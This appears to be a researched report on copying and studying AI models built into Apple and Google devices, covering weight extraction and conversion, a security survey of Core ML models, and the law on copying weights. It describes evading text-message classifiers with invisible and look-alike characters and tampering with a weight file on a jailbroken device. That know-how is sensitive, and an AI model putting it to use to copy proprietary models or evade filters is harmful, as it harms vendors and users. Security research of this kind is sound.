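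The toolkit gave outsiders much of what an extraction would have, including a model they could run, inspect and calculate gradients for. This was not extraction, though, because nobody took the weights out of a product.

Apple also included a draft model, a smaller language model that speeds up the main one. The draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once, which takes about as long as producing a single token. It accepts the proposals up to the first one it would reject. If the draft model suggests four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, the main model produces on average

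1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4

tokens per step instead of one. The first term is the token that the main model always supplies itself. With the usual form of this method, a copier who lacked the draft model would get answers of the same quality, only more slowly.

A developer's own adapter took up about 160 MB, several times the size Apple had given in 2024 for its own adapters. Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 training examples for a simple task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. It recommended trying better instructions before training an adapter, and its documentation, quoted by the developer Crosley (2026), advised against adapters for most apps because of the space they need.

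### A conversion that dropped Apple's limits

scouzi1966, in *AFM7 MLX Toolkit*, went a step further and published programs that convert base-model.pt for MLX, Apple's open-source machine-learning software for Macs. The project's documentation warns users not to distribute the weights, and they have to get the file from Apple's toolkit themselves.

The main attraction of the converted model was that it could consider more text at once. Apple's programming interface limits this context to 4,096 tokens, including the answer. The converted model accepts 32,768, which scouzi1966 describes as the limit of its training. Apple's 2025 report mentions training on sequences of up to 65,000 tokens, so the model may be able to handle more.

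The documentation also gives dimensions for the 2025 model that are missing from Apple's report. The table compares them with the dimensions Apple published for the 2024 model.

| | 2024 model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 56 |
| Numbers per token | 3,072 | 2,048 |
| Query heads | 24 | 16 |
| Key and value heads | 8 | 2 |
| Vocabulary | 49,000 | 153,600 |

(Heads are parts of a layer that look back at earlier text independently of one another.)

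These figures agree well with what Apple disclosed. Of the 56 layers, 35 calculate their own keys and values and 21 reuse them, the same 62.5% to 37.5% split as in Apple's report. The markers for the start and end of a turn are tokens 150,000 and 150,001, which suggests the vocabulary has 150,000 ordinary tokens, as Apple said, followed by a block reserved for special ones.

One figure is wrong. scouzi1966 gives the model about 6 billion weights, twice Apple's number, but the file sizes in the same document mostly contradict this:

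| Format | Size listed | Weights implied |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 11.6 GB | 2.9 billion |
| 8 bits | about 5.8 GB | 5.8 billion |
| 4 bits | about 1.8 GB | at most 3.6 billion |

The 8-bit size is probably an error, because it is exactly half the 32-bit size when it should be about a quarter. The model has about 2.9 billion weights.

The dimensions also help explain how much memory a longer context needs. If each head uses 128 numbers, as in the 2024 model, the 35 layers store 35 × 2 × 2 × 128 = 17,920 numbers for every token. At 8 bits each, that is 73 MB for 4,096 tokens and 587 MB for 32,768. The larger amount hardly matters on a desktop computer, but it would be a lot for a phone that has to keep other apps open.

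It is unclear how closely the converted model matches the one on an iPhone, and no one has published a comparison of their answers. The installed model has 2-bit weights and runs on the Neural Engine, Apple's processor for AI models, while the converted one runs on the graphics processor with 32-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Apple also rounds the stored keys and values to 8 bits, but scouzi1966 turned this rounding off in the converted model because the MLX code that imitates it corrupted the keys and values under some conditions. Any of these differences could occasionally change a word, which may then change the rest of the answer.

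There is indirect evidence that the toolkit's weights are close to the installed model's. Developers trained adapters on the toolkit's weights and used those adapters with the installed model. An adapter only adds corrections to particular weights, so this would work poorly if the two sets differed much.

The conversion does not include Apple's own feature adapters, which were not among the toolkit's listed contents. Someone who used it to summarize email would be using the general model without the adapter specialized for that task.

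### One adapter for one version of the model

An adapter's dependence on its base model caused developers a good deal of trouble. For example, an adapter might add 0.10 to a base model weight of 0.30 because 0.40 works best for some task. If Apple retrains the base model and the weight becomes 0.42, the adapter raises it to 0.52. Across millions of weights, such errors can make the model's answers useless.

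The toolkit therefore wrote a signature of 40 hexadecimal digits into each adapter, and the operating system compared it with the installed model's signature. If they differed, the system refused to load the adapter and did not show the required signature. In August 2025, developers found that the fourth beta of macOS 26 rejected adapters they had trained with the toolkit's second test version. The signature is as long as a SHA-1 hash, a common type of file fingerprint, but the developers could not tell what Apple had hashed.

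The signature is meant to prevent errors and does not keep the base model secret. It also helped anyone studying the weights, because it tied the toolkit's copy of the model to particular versions of Apple's systems.

Apple released three versions of the toolkit and later withdrew the first two, which were betas. An app that supported several versions of the base model needed a separately trained adapter for each. scouzi1966's *maclocal-api* lists AFMTrainer, a program meant to make training easier on Macs and Linux machines.

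Apple ended support for adapters with its 2026 operating systems, version 27. When a developer asked on Apple's forum for a compatible toolkit, Apple replied, "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27" (*Adapter Training Toolkit*). On its toolkit page, Apple now describes version 26.0.0 as the last release and incompatible with the new systems. Apple gave no reason in either place.

Developers who downloaded the toolkit still have a working copy of the 2025 model. In Apple's own tests, people comparing text answers preferred the 2025 model's 2026 successor on 45.6% of prompts and the older model on 23.3%. Apple has not offered a similar download of the new model's weights, so outsiders would have to extract them from a device.

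### The 2026 models

Apple put two language models on its devices in 2026. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights, like its predecessors. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion and handles speech and pictures as well as text. It runs only on Apple's more powerful devices, and the only iPhones that can run it are those with 12 GB of memory, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*.

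A phone could not normally run a model that large, because all the weights would have to be in working memory. Apple keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only part of it. Most of the weights belong to "experts", sections of the network that the model can use or leave out. When a prompt arrives, a small network selects a set of experts, and the phone copies them into memory alongside other weights that are always active. The small network periodically updates the selection as the model generates its answer. Depending on the task, 1 billion to 4 billion weights are in use at a time.

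Many large models choose experts separately for each token. Flash storage is too slow for switching experts that often, so Apple's model keeps the same experts for a longer stretch of text.

Apple says it compressed its 2026 models substantially but does not say how many bits per weight this one uses. The table shows the space it would need at two plausible values.

| Bits per weight | Full model in flash | Active part in memory |
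|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 GB | 0.25 to 1 GB |
| 4 | 10 GB | 0.5 to 2 GB |

Sun and colleagues got around encryption in Android apps by searching memory for the decrypted model. The same approach would capture at most a fifth of AFM 3 Core Advanced at any moment. The active part forms a complete smaller model, so a captured portion might in principle run by itself, but it would suit only the kind of request being processed at the time. Collecting the rest would take many different prompts, with no easy way to know when the collection was complete.

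Copying the files from flash would capture the whole model at once. The copier would then have to decode 20 billion weights instead of 3 billion, identify the network that selects experts, and write software that selects them in the same way. The software would also have to swap experts in and out of memory, unless the computer had enough memory to hold them all. There is no known public copy of either 2026 model, though they had been in general release for only a few months by December.

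Apple's new image generator, ADM 3 Cloud, runs on Apple's servers, so nobody can extract it from a phone or Mac. Neither of the two on-device models on Apple's list generates images. Earlier versions of the image generator may remain on devices that have not been updated.

Apple says it built the 2026 models in collaboration with Google. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Apple distilled them from Gemini models that it has not identified. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, called the result "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". Extracting the files from an iPhone would therefore not give anyone Gemini's weights. But a public copy would concern both companies, because Apple's models gained part of their ability from Google's.

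## The 2026 survey of models inside Apple's operating systems

Besides the language model, Apple's operating systems contain hundreds of smaller models that each do one narrow job, such as recognizing Siri's wake word, predicting when a battery will charge or sorting text messages. In November 2026, Agyemang and colleagues published what they believe is the first systematic security study of these models. Earlier researchers had looked mainly at apps. Sun and colleagues studied Android apps, and *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) reports that developers had obfuscated only 10.63% of the models in the iPhone apps it covers.

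### What the researchers collected

Agyemang and colleagues gathered 1,137 Core ML artifacts from six system images and two devices. An artifact could be a compiled model, an uncompiled one or a loose file of model data.

| Source | Artifacts |
|---|---|
| Test device with iOS 26.1 | 463 |
| iPadOS 26.0.1 image | 253 |
| iOS 26.0 image | 248 |
| tvOS 26.6 image | 102 |
| iPhone X with a version from the iOS 16.7 era | 30 |
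| Additional models from an iOS 26.1 image | 19 |
| macOS 26.5 image | 17 |
| iOS 12.5.8 image | 5 |

The test device was a virtual one, which the researchers ran as software and had jailbroken.

The total counts copies, so the number of different models is much smaller. For example, the 11 artifacts marked as retrainable on the device are copies of only three models. The total also underrepresents the Mac, because it includes the 17 uncompiled models from the macOS image but not the 361 compiled models from a local Mac. The survey covered no operating system images for the Apple Watch or Vision Pro.

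The survey covers only Core ML. Apple introduced a second framework, described in its *Core AI*, with the version 27 systems. The new framework has its own file format. In *Core ML RIP?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer recommends Core AI for generative models and says Core ML is still supported for older kinds of model, such as decision trees. The newest system in the collection is version 26.6, so the counts don't show how Apple stores models in the new format.

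Agyemang and colleagues found all nine versions of the Core ML format in use. Version 1 was the most common, with 351 artifacts. According to Apple's *Core ML Model*, version 1 dates from iOS 11, and the version number goes up whenever a change breaks compatibility with older software.

They wrote two main tools. A static analyzer examined the files without running them, recording each one's format, size and metadata and testing whether its weights were readable. The converter turned 155 of 855 compiled models back into loadable ones, 82 from firmware and 73 from the test device. It tested each result in a separate process so that a crash would not stop the whole run. A failed conversion doesn't mean that Apple had protected the weights, because the converter also has to rebuild the model's structure and can fail at that even when all the weights are readable.

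### How the analyzer recognized readable weights

The analyzer classified 368 of the 1,137 artifacts as having readable weights. For these artifacts, it found 281 weight files totaling 369.61 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). There are fewer weight files than artifacts, probably because an uncompiled model keeps its weights inside the model file instead of in a separate one.

To test a file, the analyzer read a sample of up to 64 KiB as ordinary floating-point numbers and checked whether they were distributed as weights usually are. Most weights in a neural network are close to zero. Encrypted data looks random, and random 32-bit patterns produce numbers of every size from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸. Only about 6% of these numbers are between 0.0001 and 10 in size. A 64 KiB sample holds 16,384 numbers at 32 bits each, so an encrypted file would practically never resemble weights by chance.

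The test is less convincing when all the numbers in a sample are the same. Of the 281 files, 43 passed only on such zero-variance samples. A long run of identical values is good evidence against encryption, but it could be padding or an unused part of the file, so it doesn't show that the analyzer found anything learned in training. Excluding these files leaves 238, totaling 177.14 MiB.

The 43 doubtful files make up only 15% of the files but 52% of the data, or 192.47 MiB. Excluding them under the stricter test leaves 177.14 MiB of readable data. The true amount may well be higher, because a sample from another part of a doubtful file might have contained varied weights.

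### Why the other models are not necessarily encrypted

The remaining 769 artifacts did not count as readable, but this is weak evidence that Apple encrypted them. The analyzer listed 687 weight files altogether, including the 281 above:

| Result of the scan | Files |
|---|---|
| Recognizable 32-bit weights | 281 |
| Recognizable 16-bit weights | 3 |
| Less than 64 bytes, too small to judge | 37 |
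| Not recognized | 366 |

Agyemang and colleagues read the 366 unrecognized files with other programs they had written for particular formats. At least 91 of these files belong to tree ensembles, which compute an answer through many short chains of yes-or-no tests on their inputs. The scan did not recognize their layout, but a program written for it could read the numbers.

Quantization can also cause errors in a test designed for 32-bit numbers. For example, the 8-bit weights 12, −3, 7 and 20 occupy 32 bits when stored in a row. A program that reads them as one floating-point number gets about 7 × 10⁻²⁷, which looks nothing like a weight, although a program written for the format would read all four correctly. In the collection, 262 artifacts declared quantized storage, and the researchers regard 368 as a minimum partly because the scan may have missed readable weights in these artifacts.

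Encryption in a Core ML model can usually be recognized. Pastuszak describes two signs of it in models from apps: a folder named "encryptioninfo" inside the model's own folder, and model files that are unreadable throughout. Agyemang and colleagues report that their analyzer recognized no encryption or obfuscation in any of the weight formats they found. The analyzer might have missed an unfamiliar scheme, so this does not prove that every model is unencrypted.

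### Build information left in the files

Apple had also left traces of its development process in 463 artifacts. The most revealing were in the 166 models whose programs Apple had stored in MIL, a readable language for describing a network's operations. All of them contained a code that apparently identifies the model in an internal Apple database. They also recorded the versions of the compiler and other tools Apple used, such as the software for converting models from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

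Each build of a model has its own database code, so outsiders can tell whether two releases contain the same build. Agyemang and colleagues think the codes could also help people identify models that Apple has not announced. But a code doesn't show what a model does, and a plain file name is more useful for that, as it was for NeuralHash.

One description included the address of a file in Apple's internal cloud storage. The researchers tried it on the storage provider's public servers, which returned "not found" errors. The address therefore showed how Apple names its files but gave no access to them.

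### The text-message filters

The researchers describe in particular detail a group of models that sort text messages from unknown senders. Apple introduced the feature in India with iOS 14 and extended it to Brazil with iOS 15, 9to5Mac reported. It is on by default in both countries, according to Apple's *Text Message Filtering & Privacy* (2025), and sorts messages on the device into transactions, such as a bank's payment notice, and promotions.

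Apple's *View conversations from unknown senders in Messages on your iPhone* describes a related feature that lets iOS 26 users in the United States, Brazil and India choose which kinds of messages from unknown senders trigger a notification. Agyemang and colleagues found filters for the same three countries.

A main model first classifies each message as promotional or transactional. A second model then sorts the transactional messages into orders, reminders, finance and others. These labels match some of the subcategories that 9to5Mac listed for message-filtering apps in iOS 16.

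The main models for India and Brazil take the text itself as input. Core ML first uses an embedding to represent the text as lists of 640 numbers. A nine-layer network then detects patterns in these lists. Each layer slides a small window along the message and combines what is in it, so later layers cover longer stretches of text. The Indian model is only 1.42 MiB.

The researchers compared the two models' descriptions field by field and found that they differ only in which embedding they name. Yet the models performed very differently on a set of 20 messages.

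| Model | Input | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| India, main model | Text | 20 |
| Brazil, main model | Text | 11 |
| Brazil, older model | Text | 17 |
| Model from the iPhone X | Text | 20 |
| United States, main model | Array of numbers | Not measured |

The Brazilian main model labeled all ten transactional messages correctly but only one of the ten promotional ones. It would have scored almost as well by labeling every message transactional. Agyemang and colleagues suspect that its embedding was not working properly. The embedding is downloaded separately, and the model did not load when they first tried it on the test device because the embedding was missing. The model loaded in a later session, after the embedding had been downloaded.

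The researchers appear to have used the same 20 messages for every model, so the Brazilian model may also have judged messages in a language it was not trained on. The older Brazilian model answered 17 correctly, so language is probably not the whole explanation. Either way, 11 out of 20 is a poor guide to how well the filter works for people in Brazil.

### The missing American tokenizer

Apple built the American filter differently. Its main model is a 21-layer network that Apple converted from PyTorch. It takes an array of 512 positions with 256 numbers each, rather than text. The recovered files didn't include the tokenizer or embedding that would turn a message into this array.

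The researchers' substitute treats every character as a token. It generates a list of 256 pseudo-random numbers for each character, always the same for the same character, and fills the array with the lists for up to 512 characters so that the network can calculate an answer.

That answer has little to do with the meaning of the message. Apple's own component might, for example, give "sale" and "discount" similar lists of numbers, and the network would learn that such lists tend to indicate a promotion. The substitute represents "sale" as four unrelated lists, one for each letter, which the network was not trained on. The copy therefore can't filter messages properly, even though every weight in the network is correct. This is presumably why the researchers did not report its accuracy on text.

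Someone trying to complete the copy might find the missing component in Apple's program code or in another download. They might also use a jailbroken phone to record the arrays that Apple's software passes to the network, then work backward from those. People who copied Gboard's speech recognizer had a similar problem because the app's own code prepared the sound for the network.

The test device did contain the settings for interpreting the American model's output. The filter treats a message as promotional only if its score is at least 0.85, so a message that scores 0.84 counts as transactional. The settings also include lists for word patterns like those in Apple Intelligence's safety rules, but the lists were empty. In the files the researchers recovered, a message's label depends only on the networks' output.

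### What the researchers measured with the copies

Agyemang and colleagues made 82,085 predictions with 221 models or copies of models that they could run, to see how easily altered inputs changed the answers. Inserting zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen, between the letters of each message changed the Indian filter's label for 13 of the 20 messages. Replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same changed the label for 10.

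The same invisible characters changed 14 of 20 answers from the American network, but only with the substitute for Apple's tokenizer. The researchers present this as an approximate upper limit for the real filter. The limit is uncertain because they had no measurement of the real filter to compare it with.

The researchers also wrote ten phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The filters labeled eight or nine of them transactional without any tampering. However, the main models have only two labels, and a fake bank message looks more like a real one than like an advertisement. The result shows that the filter is not a defense against fraud, and Apple doesn't describe it as one. The researchers tested only the labels, so they don't know where an iPhone would have put the messages.

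These attacks required only the ability to run the model, whereas the people who forged NeuralHash matches needed the weights to calculate gradients. In principle, someone could test the Indian filter by sending texts to an iPhone, but a copy on a computer makes thousands of trials practical.

Some of the more dramatic results are weak evidence about real attacks. The researchers changed up to 100% of one unidentified model's answers by setting all its inputs to zero or all to one, which is unlikely in normal use. Replacing one token changed the first suggestion of a macOS code-completion model in 18 of 21 tests. When the researchers prepared the input differently, the first suggestion did not change, and they could not explain the discrepancy.

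The files also contained details of models that Apple had described only in general terms. For example, Apple has published an account of how its devices listen for Siri's wake word. From the iOS 26.1 image, Agyemang and colleagues recovered 14 versions or copies of a wake-word network, each with five main layers and 163 possible output classes. They could read exactly how the layers were arranged and how Apple had quantized them.

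### A 16-byte change on a jailbroken device

The researchers also tested whether they could alter a model. They chose one that helps decide whether to group a user's recent events together or show the latest first. Its weight file is 208 bytes. They overwrote 16 of those bytes, enough for four 32-bit weights, with extreme values. On seven of eight test inputs, the model switched from grouping events to showing the latest. On the eighth, it gave both choices equal probability.

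Core ML loaded the altered file without an error, and Agyemang and colleagues found no check of individual weight files in the parts of the software they inspected. But they could alter the file only because the test device was jailbroken, which let them bypass the sealed system volume. Restarting the device restored the original file.

The researchers called the model directly and did not see the change affect any suggestion a user would receive. They recommend that Apple check each weight file when it loads. This would have caught their edit, although an attacker who already controlled the device's startup might be able to disable that check too.

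### Apple's reply and the unpublished weights

Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports. One was about a hand-gesture model that crashes any program that loads it through Core ML. The crash happened in all four attempts on an ordinary iPad Pro, apparently because Apple's software reads past the end of the weight file. The other two were about the internal database codes and the cloud-storage address.

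Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports. It replied that the fault crashes only the program that loads the model and "does not cross a security boundary". The researchers agree, because the fault only lets an app crash itself, which any app can already do, and they found no way to use it to alter memory or gain extra access. Their test video did not crash the Apple service that recognizes hand gestures, and the service later ran for 13.7 hours without failing.

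They chose not to report the missing check on weight files because exploiting it requires control of the device. They also did not report the filters' performance on phishing because they considered it a question of quality. None of the three reports was about the readable weights, so it is unclear from Apple's reply whether the company minds people reading them.

The researchers published their tools, test results and a description of every artifact, but no weights, tokenizers or prompts. Their program for reproducing the crash requires users to supply the hand-gesture model. The descriptions give each model's name and location, and the tools include the converter, so anyone with a suitable device or firmware image can repeat the extraction. Ygvar had done much the same for NeuralHash in 2021.

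## Licence terms, copyright and takedowns

Agyemang and colleagues published no weights because they considered them Apple's property, but it is less certain that they are Apple's property in law. A vendor that objects to a copied model could sue for breach of its license terms, copyright infringement or misuse of a trade secret. In the United States, it could also object if someone broke encryption to reach the file. License terms bind only the people who accepted them, and someone who downloads Gemini Nano from Hugging Face may never have accepted Chrome's. The vendor's case against that person depends largely on whether it has a copyright in the weights, since copyright binds everyone.

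### What users agree to

Apple's *iOS and iPadOS Software License Agreement* for iOS 14, which contained NeuralHash, covers the device's software and "any data that came with your Device". That wording is broad enough to include model weights even if a court would not call them software. Section 2(d) forbids users to copy, decompile, reverse engineer, decrypt or modify this material, or to "enable others to" do so. The last phrase could apply to someone who publishes a converter but not the weights. The ban does not apply where local law overrides it.

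The same license lets owners download updates for their own devices and keep one backup copy. It does not let them download firmware for devices they do not own or control. Breaking any term ends the license automatically and requires the user to stop using the software, so an iPhone owner who copies a model is formally required to stop using the phone.

Apple's newer terms mention models explicitly. The *visionOS Software License Agreement*, for the Vision Pro headset, repeats the ban and lists "language models" among the system files that Apple may install automatically. The separate usage terms for Apple Intelligence do not mention copying models, but they allow Apple to cut off a user's access to the features. In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer quotes a notice under which users of Apple's command-line tool for its models agree not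 to "programmatically access or use Apple models" through Apple's software unless Apple expressly permits it. That could restrict even calling a model in place, without copying it.

Google (2025) applies its general terms of service to Chrome and adds only a notice about video patents. The general terms for the United States, which Google (2026) last updated in July, forbid users to "copy, modify, distribute, sell, or lease any part of our services or software". They also forbid reverse engineering Google's machine-learning models "to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information", except as the law allows. Copying weights.bin requires no reverse engineering, so the ban on copying and distribution fits the 2024 uploads better, although the uploaders would have accepted an earlier version of the terms.

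Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developers who use its cloud models from attempting to extract the underlying models, and give "parameter weights" as an example. Chrome's terms contain no such clause, although Chrome puts the weights on the user's disk and the cloud service does not.

Apple has the clearest contractual position with its adapter training toolkit, which included a working copy of its language model, because developers had to accept terms before downloading it. The public download page does not set out those terms, but when a developer reported a broken link, an Apple engineer advised accepting the latest Developer Program License Agreement first (scwl, in *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*). Everyone who downloaded the toolkit from Apple therefore had a developer account and an agreement with the company, whereas most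 people who copied models from products are known only by pseudonyms.

### Whether copyright covers weights

US copyright law protects "original works of authorship". In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that an ordinary alphabetical telephone directory was not original, however much work had gone into compiling it. Copyright therefore does not protect a model merely because it was expensive to train. A person must have made creative choices that are present in the model.

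The main argument against copyright in model weights is that nobody chooses their values. Engineers choose the model's structure, training data and training settings, but an algorithm then adjusts billions of weights to reduce the model's errors. US law also excludes processes and methods of operation from copyright, and weights are arguably part of a method of calculation. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. That case concerned a picture credited entirely to a machine, so it does not settle the status of weights whose makers directed the training.

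A vendor could reply that its staff shaped the model by selecting data, writing example answers and retraining it until they liked its behavior. It could also point out that copyright protects compiled programs even though no programmer picks their individual bytes.

Compiled software is an imperfect comparison for model weights. A compiler translates a programmer's text by fixed rules, so the programmer's expression survives in another form. Training has no such text to translate, and much of the data usually comes from other people, so it would be hard to identify the vendor's own expression in the weights. The argument against copyright protection therefore seems stronger for the bare weights, but no US court appears to have decided the question.

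Vendors treat model weights as their property. For example, the license for a research model that Apple published on Hugging Face lists "trained model weights" among the licensed material and allows their use only for scientific research. Claiming rights in the weights does not by itself give Apple a copyright in them.

Other files in these cases are more likely than the weights to be protected by copyright. People wrote Apple's instructions to its language model, although some may be too short or functional to protect. The Windows library in dejanseo's copy of Gemini Nano is ordinary program code, so including it gave Google an easier copyright claim than the weights alone would have.

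Before suing for infringement in the United States, the owner of a US work must normally apply to register it and wait for the Copyright Office's decision. Google would therefore have to explain to the Office which parts of Gemini Nano a human had authored. It would also have to sue within three years. For the upload of 16 June 2024, that period could end as early as June 2027, though some courts count from when the owner discovers the infringement, and each new copy can give rise to a new claim.

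### Trade secrets in a file that millions of people have

Trade-secret law does not require a human author. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

Weights fit part of this definition well. They are expensive to produce, and a competitor could save money by using them. Google and Apple did not publish the weights of their built-in language models for general use, and their terms forbid copying.

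A trade secret claim is difficult because the vendor gives the file to every user. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Chrome's users promise not to copy the software, which is different from promising to keep its contents secret. Google also stored the 2024 weights unencrypted under an obvious name, which would make it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable measures to keep them secret.

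Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a trade secret. A vendor could argue that it becomes improper when the user has agreed not to do it. It is disputed whether a standard licence that few people read can have that effect.

Software companies have long kept secrets in the programs they sell by distributing the compiled program without the readable source code. A vendor of a built-in model can likewise keep its training data, methods and original high-precision weights secret. But the product uses the compressed weights on the device, so anyone who copies them has the working model.

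Test versions are different because Apple asks testers to keep them confidential. Its public beta agreement, dated 9 September 2024, treats pre-release software and information about it as confidential, and forbids testers to decrypt or publish it (Apple, 2024). The agreement makes an exception for information that is already legitimately public. devanxd2000 had posted about Apple's instructions about five weeks earlier, so an older version of the agreement or Apple's separate developer terms may have applied. This secrecy ends once Apple includes the same files in a general release, because people can then read them without joining the beta program.

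### Breaking encryption under US law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law of 1998, forbids circumventing technical protection that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, according to the Federal Register (2024). Circumvention includes decrypting a work without the owner's permission, and it can be unlawful even if no infringing copy is made. The section also bans distributing tools designed mainly for circumvention.

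The Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on circumventing access controls matters much more for an encrypted model than for an unencrypted one. Someone who copies an unencrypted file from their own folder has not circumvented anything, although the copying may still infringe copyright. Weak protection can still "effectively" control access under the Act. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal court in New York applied the ban to the weak encryption on DVDs.

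The table gives a rough assessment of how section 1201 would apply to the main cases if they came before a US court.

| What people copied or read | Obstacle they overcame | Risk under section 1201 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano from Chrome | None | Very low |
| NeuralHash | Compression that needs no key, and an undocumented format | Low |
| Gboard's speech models | Every byte combined with the same fixed byte | Arguable |
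| Chrome's speech library | A secret key and a check on the calling program | Substantial |
| Apple Intelligence's safety rules | Encryption | Substantial |

Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, so it may not cover model weights, whose copyright status is uncertain. If weights have no copyright, decrypting a file that contains nothing else should not violate the section. A vendor could reduce this uncertainty by encrypting the weights together with program code, which copyright clearly protects.

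Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One covers good-faith security research. The researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device or have permission from the computer's owner or operator. The work must be only to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in an environment designed to avoid harm. The researcher must use the results mainly to improve security or safety and must not handle them in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

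Someone who decrypted an image-matching model to look for forged matches would have a fair argument that this was security research, and a stronger one than someone who decrypted a list of banned words out of curiosity. Publishing a complete decrypted model would be hard to reconcile with the exemption's condition about infringement. The exemption also applies only to "computer programs", a term that may not include model weights. A researcher who meets every condition can still be liable under other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

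Another exemption allows people to jailbreak phones, but only to run lawfully obtained apps with the phone's software or to remove software. Copying an iPhone's models is a different purpose. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Rulemaking Proceedings Under Section 1201 of Title 17*, the exemptions renewed in 2024 last until October 2027. They cover only circumvention, not the distribution of tools for it.

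### The 2024 request for an AI research exemption

In the same 2024 proceeding, researchers asked for an exemption to study the "trustworthiness" of generative AI. They wanted to test whether systems produced biased, sexually explicit or infringing material, and said section 1201 barred them from bypassing safeguards such as account checks. Opponents replied that the request was too broad and premature, and that the researchers had not clearly explained which protections they needed to bypass.

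The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that advises on exemption requests, supported an exemption modeled on the one for security research. It thought section 1201 did not apply to most of the proposed activities, but that some prompts might count as circumvention. It also believed researchers who said fear of the law was discouraging their work.

The Copyright Office recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian agreed. The Office found that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their online platforms, so an exemption from section 1201 would not help. If a company closes a researcher's account, for example, the researcher loses access whether or not the law permits circumvention. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, an official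 at the Office, as saying that the decision was not a judgment on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

The Copyright Office's reasoning in its 2024 decision does not carry over to built-in models. The Office had narrowed the request to generative AI that companies offer as an online service. Closing a person's account does not stop them from studying a model already on their computer, so section 1201 may be a real obstacle if the file is encrypted. The decision leaves room for a narrower request about encrypted models on devices.

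### EU rules on studying software

The European Union's Software Directive of 2009 gives lawful users some rights that a contract cannot remove. They may observe, study and test a program while using it normally, to work out the ideas behind it. They may also decompile parts of it when this is necessary to make an independently created program work with it. They may not use what they learn to write a program that copies the original's expression.

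These rights matter to Google's European users because the law of their own country governs their contract. Google's terms for Belgium apply that law to residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland (Google, 2026), whereas California law governs the US terms. Both versions contain the same bans on copying and reverse engineering, but the directive overrides the European ban on reverse engineering where they conflict.

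The EU Software Directive protects computer programs and does not mention weights. If weights are only data that a program reads, neither the directive's protection nor its exceptions apply to them. If they count as a program, the right to decompile would still be of little help to someone extracting them, because making other software work with a model rarely requires copying all its weights.

The EU rules are more useful to someone working out a file format. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Software Directive does not protect the format of a program's data files. The ruling supports writing software to read Apple's compiled models, but it does not permit publishing the weights inside them.

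The EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive also allows people to learn a product's secrets by taking apart a lawfully acquired copy, unless they have a valid duty not to. A license clause forbidding this may therefore have more force in the EU than in the United States.

### How a takedown works

A vendor can ask a website to remove a copy of its model without going to court. Under section 512 of US copyright law, the copyright owner sends the site a signed notice that identifies the work and the infringing material. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorized to act for the owner. The site protects itself from liability by removing the material promptly.

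The uploader can respond to a takedown notice with a counter-notice. The site then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the vendor sues. Neither GitHub nor Hugging Face has to decide whether weights are protected by copyright.

GitHub publishes the takedown notices it receives. If a complaint concerns only part of a repository, GitHub usually gives the owner about one business day to remove that part before disabling the whole repository. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to accept notices about any illegal content, so a vendor could also use one to report a stolen trade secret.

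A converter raises a different issue because it may contain none of the vendor's files. The closest precedent is youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. GitHub removed it in October 2020 after the US recording industry's trade association complained that it circumvented YouTube's protections. GitHub restored it in November and promised that legal and technical experts would review future complaints of this kind. A converter should be easier to defend than youtube-dl was if it reads an unencrypted model, but would be harder to defend if it decrypts one.

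Public accounts of the copied built-in models do not mention a takedown notice from Apple, Google or Microsoft, and one copy of Gemini Nano was still online after about two years. This is weak evidence that no vendor sent a notice. If none did, a vendor may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to the copy or having a court examine its claim to the weights. Under Google's terms, the company does not give up its rights by delaying action.

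### What people chose to publish

The people who extracted or read these files made different choices about what to release:

| Case | Published | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash (Ygvar) | Conversion instructions and a program that computes hashes | The model |
| Apple's keyboard model (Cook) | Analysis and scripts for watching predictions and listing the vocabulary | The weights |
| Gemini Nano (wave-on-discord) | The complete weights file | Chrome's text-safety model |
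| Apple Intelligence's safety rules (BlueFalconHD) | The decrypted rules | Model weights, which were not needed |
| Apple's toolkit model (scouzi1966) | Conversion programs | The weights |
| Apple's smaller models (Agyemang and colleagues) | Analysis, test results and tools | Weights, tokenizers and prompts |

Publishing only a converter avoids the most direct copyright claim, because the author distributes their own code and each user supplies the vendor's files. Apple's clause against enabling others to copy still applies. Publishing only an analysis is safer, but readers then have to trust it or repeat the extraction. Agyemang and colleagues reduced that problem by also releasing their tools.

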